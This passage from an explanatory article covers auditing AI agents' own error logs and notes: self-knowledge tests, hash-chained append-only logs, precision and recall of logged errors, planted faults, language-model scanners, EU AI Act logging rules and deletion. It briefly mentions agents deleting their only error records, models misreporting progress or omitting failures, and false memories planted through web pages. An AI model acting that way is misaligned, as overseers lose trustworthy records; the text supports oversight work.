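A model relying on general knowledge could still pass this test, since time zones cause trouble for many agents. In the second test, the operator therefore has the model describe itself 20 times from its own log and 20 times from the log of an agent whose failures came mostly from broken uploads. The instructions call both "your log". Suppose 17 of the descriptions based on its own log mention time zones. Of those based on the other log, only 2 mention time zones and 16 mention uploads. The description then depends on the evidence. If 15 of the descriptions based on the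 other log had mentioned time zones, the model would probably have written the sentence about time zones whatever the log contained.

For the third test, another model reads the export agent's log and picks out the jobs it expects to be risky. It flags 27 of the 100 jobs, including the same 12 failures, and its forecasts score 0.139. That is close to the agent's 0.134, so the agent seems to have no special knowledge of itself. If the gap had been large, the operator would still have to rule out that the second model was just a worse reader, either by having each model read the other's log, as Binder and colleagues did with pairs of models, or by using a near-copy of the agent as the second model.

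In this example the note is an inference from the log. That is the most useful result for the operator because anyone with the log can check the inference. If only the agent could make the forecast, the operator would have to trust it for each new job.

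## Auditing an agent's record of itself

An auditor checking an agent's notes against its log needs to know where each entry came from and whether anyone has changed it. The audit compares the model's account of what happened with the harness's record of it.

This works only if the agent can't alter the harness's entries. Many agents can alter their own notes. With the commands in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, edit, rename and delete files, and deleting a directory removes everything in it. An agent could lose its only record of an error by deleting old files. But the operator's application runs these commands, so it can log each one somewhere the agent can't write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record for compaction. It would list the identifiers and constraints that each summary kept or dropped, and point to the full transcript.

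Keeping evidence next to the model's account can also help the agent. In *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, one memory stored each worker agent's report with its measured score, so later workers could tell real gains from ideas that only sounded plausible. On another task, the memory saved only the first line of each report, which was always the same preamble about verification. The memory was useless until the agent began saving the line that described the change instead. Reading a few entries would have exposed this fault without any statistics.

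### Detecting changes to a log

*Append-only* storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them. An administrator may still be able to bypass this restriction, so many audit logs also use a *hash chain*, which makes changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and the function is designed to stop anyone from finding a second text with the same fingerprint.

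In the log described by *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each entry has a number *n* and includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, content of entry n)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The first entry has no earlier fingerprint, so it uses a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries for the export job, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

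| Number | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query returned 4,112 rows | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Row check failed, 4,380 expected | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Model saved the note "Order times are in UTC" | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "Row check passed". An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets e5f3 instead of b94a. If the person has also replaced the stored fingerprint with e5f3, entry 3 still lists b94a as the previous fingerprint. To hide the change, they would have to update entry 3 too, which changes its fingerprint from 20d7 to, say, 91bc. The three entries are then consistent, and the auditor can detect the change only by comparing 91bc with a copy of 20d7 kept somewhere else.

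For this reason, *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that nobody can overwrite, or to a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for the same purpose. If the outside service timestamps the copy, it also shows that the entries existed by then. The copy also reveals when someone has removed the last few entries, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still consistent. Entries written since the last copy have no such protection, so copying the fingerprint once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting.

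The overhead is small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which comes to about half a megabyte for a run with 1,000 events.

Notes are meant to change, so an auditor needs a *version history* that keeps each earlier text. According to the trade site i-SCOOP, Anthropic's Managed Agents save a read-only version every time a memory changes. Deleting a memory leaves its versions in place, but deleting the whole store removes them. The service keeps recent versions indefinitely and older ones for 30 days, so a firm that audits its agents every quarter has to export the older ones before they expire.

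A hash chain proves that an entry is unaltered, but not that it is true or that the log is complete. If the harness never records an upload, the entries still have consecutive numbers and the chain shows no gap. An auditor can find some omissions by comparing the log with another system's, such as the accounting server's list of files received.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that a log should also include people's decisions. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and instructions were in use that day and who approved them. An agent's error log needs the same information, at least whenever the firm changes models.

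### Comparing entries with known failures

To check whether the model's entries are true, an auditor first draws a sample of jobs from the harness's list. Drawing them from the agent's error log would leave out every failure the agent didn't record. Tests such as the row check, or reviewers who read the traces and results, then establish which jobs failed. Reviewers should do this before they see the agent's notes, which could influence their judgement. Finally, the auditor checks whether each error entry matches a failure, using a rule fixed in advance. For example, the rule might require both to concern the same job and step.

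Suppose the sample contains 50 known failures and the agent wrote 40 error entries, of which 30 match a failure. Then

share of logged errors that were real = 30 / 40 = 75%

share of real errors that were logged = 30 / 50 = 60%

These measures are called *precision* and *recall*. The audit needs both, because an agent would have perfect recall if it reported an error on every job, and perfect precision if it reported only its most obvious crash.

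The ten entries without a match are worth rechecking, since the agent may have noticed failures the tests missed. If reviewers confirm that four of these entries describe real failures, precision rises to 34 of 40 (85%) and recall to 34 of 54 (63%).

A sample of this size leaves wide margins of error. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual formula, is 60% to 86% for the original precision and 46% to 72% for the original recall. If the agent logged 35 of 50 failures the next month, the rise in recall from 60% to 70% could easily be due to chance. If many of the failures share a cause, they are not independent, and the margins are even wider.

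An agent can log a real failure but give the wrong cause, so the auditor should score diagnoses separately. If reruns confirm the stated cause in 18 of the 30 matching entries, the agent correctly diagnosed 60% of the failures it logged, but only 36% of all 50 failures. Where a rerun can't settle the cause, the auditor should mark it as undetermined and report the number of such cases. The Reflection Repetition Rate can help the auditor choose which entries to rerun, since it identifies agents that keep giving the same diagnosis.

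Given Google's accident with penalised reasoning, the operator should use these scores to judge the log, not to penalise the agent for admitting errors.

### Finding the errors nobody logged

Most jobs succeed, so a random sample may contain few failures. Auditors can save time by reviewing a larger share of the jobs that have error entries, but they then have to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose an agent did 1,000 jobs and wrote an error entry for 100 of them. Reviewers check 50 jobs with an entry and find 40 failures, then check 50 without one and find 5. They have checked half of the jobs with entries but only one in 18 of the others. Scaling up each group gives an estimated 80 logged failures and 90 unlogged ones, so the agent logged about 47% of its failures. Without the correction, the figure would be 40 of 45, or 89%.

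This estimate depends heavily on the five unlogged failures. Finding 5 in 50 is consistent with a true rate of 4% to 21%, so the agent may have logged between about 29% and 67% of its failures.

Finding no unlogged failures is also weak evidence if the sample is small. If a share *r* of jobs contains one and a reviewer notices a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* jobs is

(1 − rs)ⁿ

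This chance drops below 5% at 74 jobs when r = 5% and s = 80%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) recommends about 75 transcripts for human reviewers under these assumptions, and about 120 for an automated reader that catches half of the problems.

*Planted errors* test for omissions more directly, because the auditor knows their number and causes. In a test copy of the export system, an operator could change the database's time setting, remove some orders, or make the upload tool report success without storing the file. Suppose the agent records 17 of 20 faults that produce an error message (85%, with an interval of 64% to 95%) but only 8 of 20 silent ones (40%, 22% to 61%). The operator then knows that the log is unreliable for silent failures. A single average would hide the difference between the two kinds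 of fault.

The test should use a copy of the memory store, or the agent may carry lessons from planted errors into its real work. Planted errors can also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so an auditor should report results for the two kinds separately. Mohl and colleagues planted flaws to help develop their automated readers, because natural examples were scarce, but left the planted ones out of their reported results.

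### Having a model read the traces

Few firms can pay people to read thousands of traces, so researchers have built tools that use language models for some of this work. In Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, language-model assistants help a person explore traces interactively, according to *Transect* (2026), which describes a related tool. Inspect Scout runs automated searches, called *scanners*, for particular patterns across a whole collection of traces. A scanner can be a keyword search or a question put to a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool accepts traces from sources including Claude Code and LangSmith, and users can compare a scanner's results with human labels. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the tool with Meridian Labs, notes that transcripts can show whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information.

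Scanners work well when the question is narrow. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built one to detect when an agent refused a cybersecurity task. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, but a language model given a detailed definition matched a researcher's labels on 400 samples with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1. They refined the definition after reviewing these results, so a new set of traces would be a fairer test.

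A model also does better when it has a list of what should have happened. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), model judges given such a list for each task agreed closely with a human rater. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the export job, the list could include 4,380 rows and a confirmed upload.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 1,634 transcripts from three sets of tasks to find behaviour such as failed tool calls and instruction violations. People checked samples of the flagged transcripts and found precision of 87%, 94% and 100%. They didn't check unflagged transcripts, so these figures don't show how much Docent missed.

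Mohl and colleagues also measured what their scanners missed. The scanners looked for four kinds of flaw in tests of agents, and people graded a sample of the same transcripts. The table gives the share of human-confirmed flaws that each model caught. The last column shows how often at least one of the two models flagged a transcript in which people found no clear flaw.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | False alarms from either |
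|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get the answer without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| The required form of the answer was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Broken tools are the closest of these to what an error log records. Using both models caught 78% of these cases, but the cases were so rare that only about one flag in seven was right, as implied by the F1 score of 0.25. Failed commands are common in agents' work, and a scanner often can't distinguish the ones that matter. For example, one set of tasks deliberately omits software packages that the agent must install, and the scanners reported them as missing.

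These figures are uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.4 on broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners, and they may have missed flaws themselves. The results are good enough for choosing which traces a person should read first, but not for treating an unflagged trace as free of errors.

A scanner can also detect an error that nobody acts on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company used a language model to judge test conversations, and a separate automatic gate decided whether each one passed. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, of which the gate caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none.

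The judge recorded more than these results suggest. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order. Its scoring form had no category for either, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A firm could make the same mistake with an error log by saving the agent's notes but never using them in a decision.

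The paper concludes that the judge was worst at problems that span several turns. A customer might ask for a price, ask two questions about caffeine, and then say "just confirm my order". To spot a mistake, a reader has to remember which order the agent had proposed. An export agent's errors can also be spread out, with the wrong date in one step and the rejected file many steps later.

The cost of automated reading grows with the length of the traces and the number of questions. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, having two models read a 200,000-token trace costs $1.20, or $1,200 for a thousand traces, not counting the cost of checking the flags. Dubois and colleagues suggest limiting a scanner to relevant messages, such as tool results, and dividing long traces into parts. This saves money but can separate a mistake from its consequence. They also recommend making the scanner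 cite the lines that support each flag, reviewing some of the traces it didn't flag, and repeating the validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

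Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as the medical devices law. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that people who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

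The export agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the two articles concern events that the system records automatically. They don't require a model to write lessons or describe its own weaknesses, they set no accuracy standard for any such notes, and they don't prescribe a hash chain. Saving or using a note could still be a relevant event for the harness to record, for example if a hiring agent rejected applicants because of a false note.

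The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it directly supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary, which could include an agent's notes. The office can fine operators that give it incorrect or misleading information, so an operator should check an agent's account of an incident before passing it on.

### Deleting data from a permanent log

EU data protection law often gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but an append-only log is meant to keep everything. The export agent's traces contain customers' orders, so a customer's deletion request could conflict with the firm's need to show what the agent did.

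*aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content separately in encrypted form and calculates each entry's fingerprint from a fingerprint of that content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software clears the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The fingerprints don't change, so the chain still passes its check. An auditor can then confirm that an event took place and what the software decided, but can no longer read the content to see whether the model described it accurately.

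A fingerprint can also reveal short or predictable content. Anyone who has the fingerprint of a phone number can find the number by calculating the fingerprint of each possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the number before calculating its fingerprint prevents this, provided the software deletes that value along with the number.

Managed Agents have a similar feature. According to i-SCOOP, an operator can remove the text of an old version of a memory but keep the record of who changed it and when. The current version can't be redacted, so the operator first has to save a new version without the sensitive text.

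Deleting one entry may leave copies elsewhere. For example, if the agent notes that a named customer often disputes invoices and a later session merges that note into a summary, the claim may stay in the summary after the note is deleted. *Always-On Agents* finds that deletion in agent memory usually edits one representation of a record and leaves the summaries and search indexes derived from it. Source fields like those in Zep can help the operator find these copies, provided that the links to sources are kept when notes are merged. Outsiders can also plant false memories, for instance through a web page the agent reads, and recorded sources make it easier to find and remove every entry that came from that page.

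Storing data outside the model provider's systems makes deletion easier but gives the operator more work. With Anthropic's memory tool, the operator's own application holds the files. If the operator also has a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic doesn't keep the data after returning a response, so the operator's log may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

### Research on governing stored memory

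Relatively little research deals with these problems. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works by the operations on stored information they address, counting many of them more than once.

| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

The survey covers only part of the literature, and many of its searches deliberately looked for work on auditing, deletion and recovery, so these topics may be even rarer in the field as a whole. But the share of works that address at least one of the last three operations rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

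When an audit finds a bad entry, the next step should be *rolling back*, or undoing the entry's effects. The operator needs to know which actions relied on the entry, so the harness has to record that link when each action happens. None of the 435 works reports how often such a recovery succeeded or what resources it took. According to the survey, the total of 27 also combines tasks of very different difficulty. Restoring an earlier note is fairly easy, reversing a half-finished job is harder, and recovering a payment that has already gone out may be impossible.
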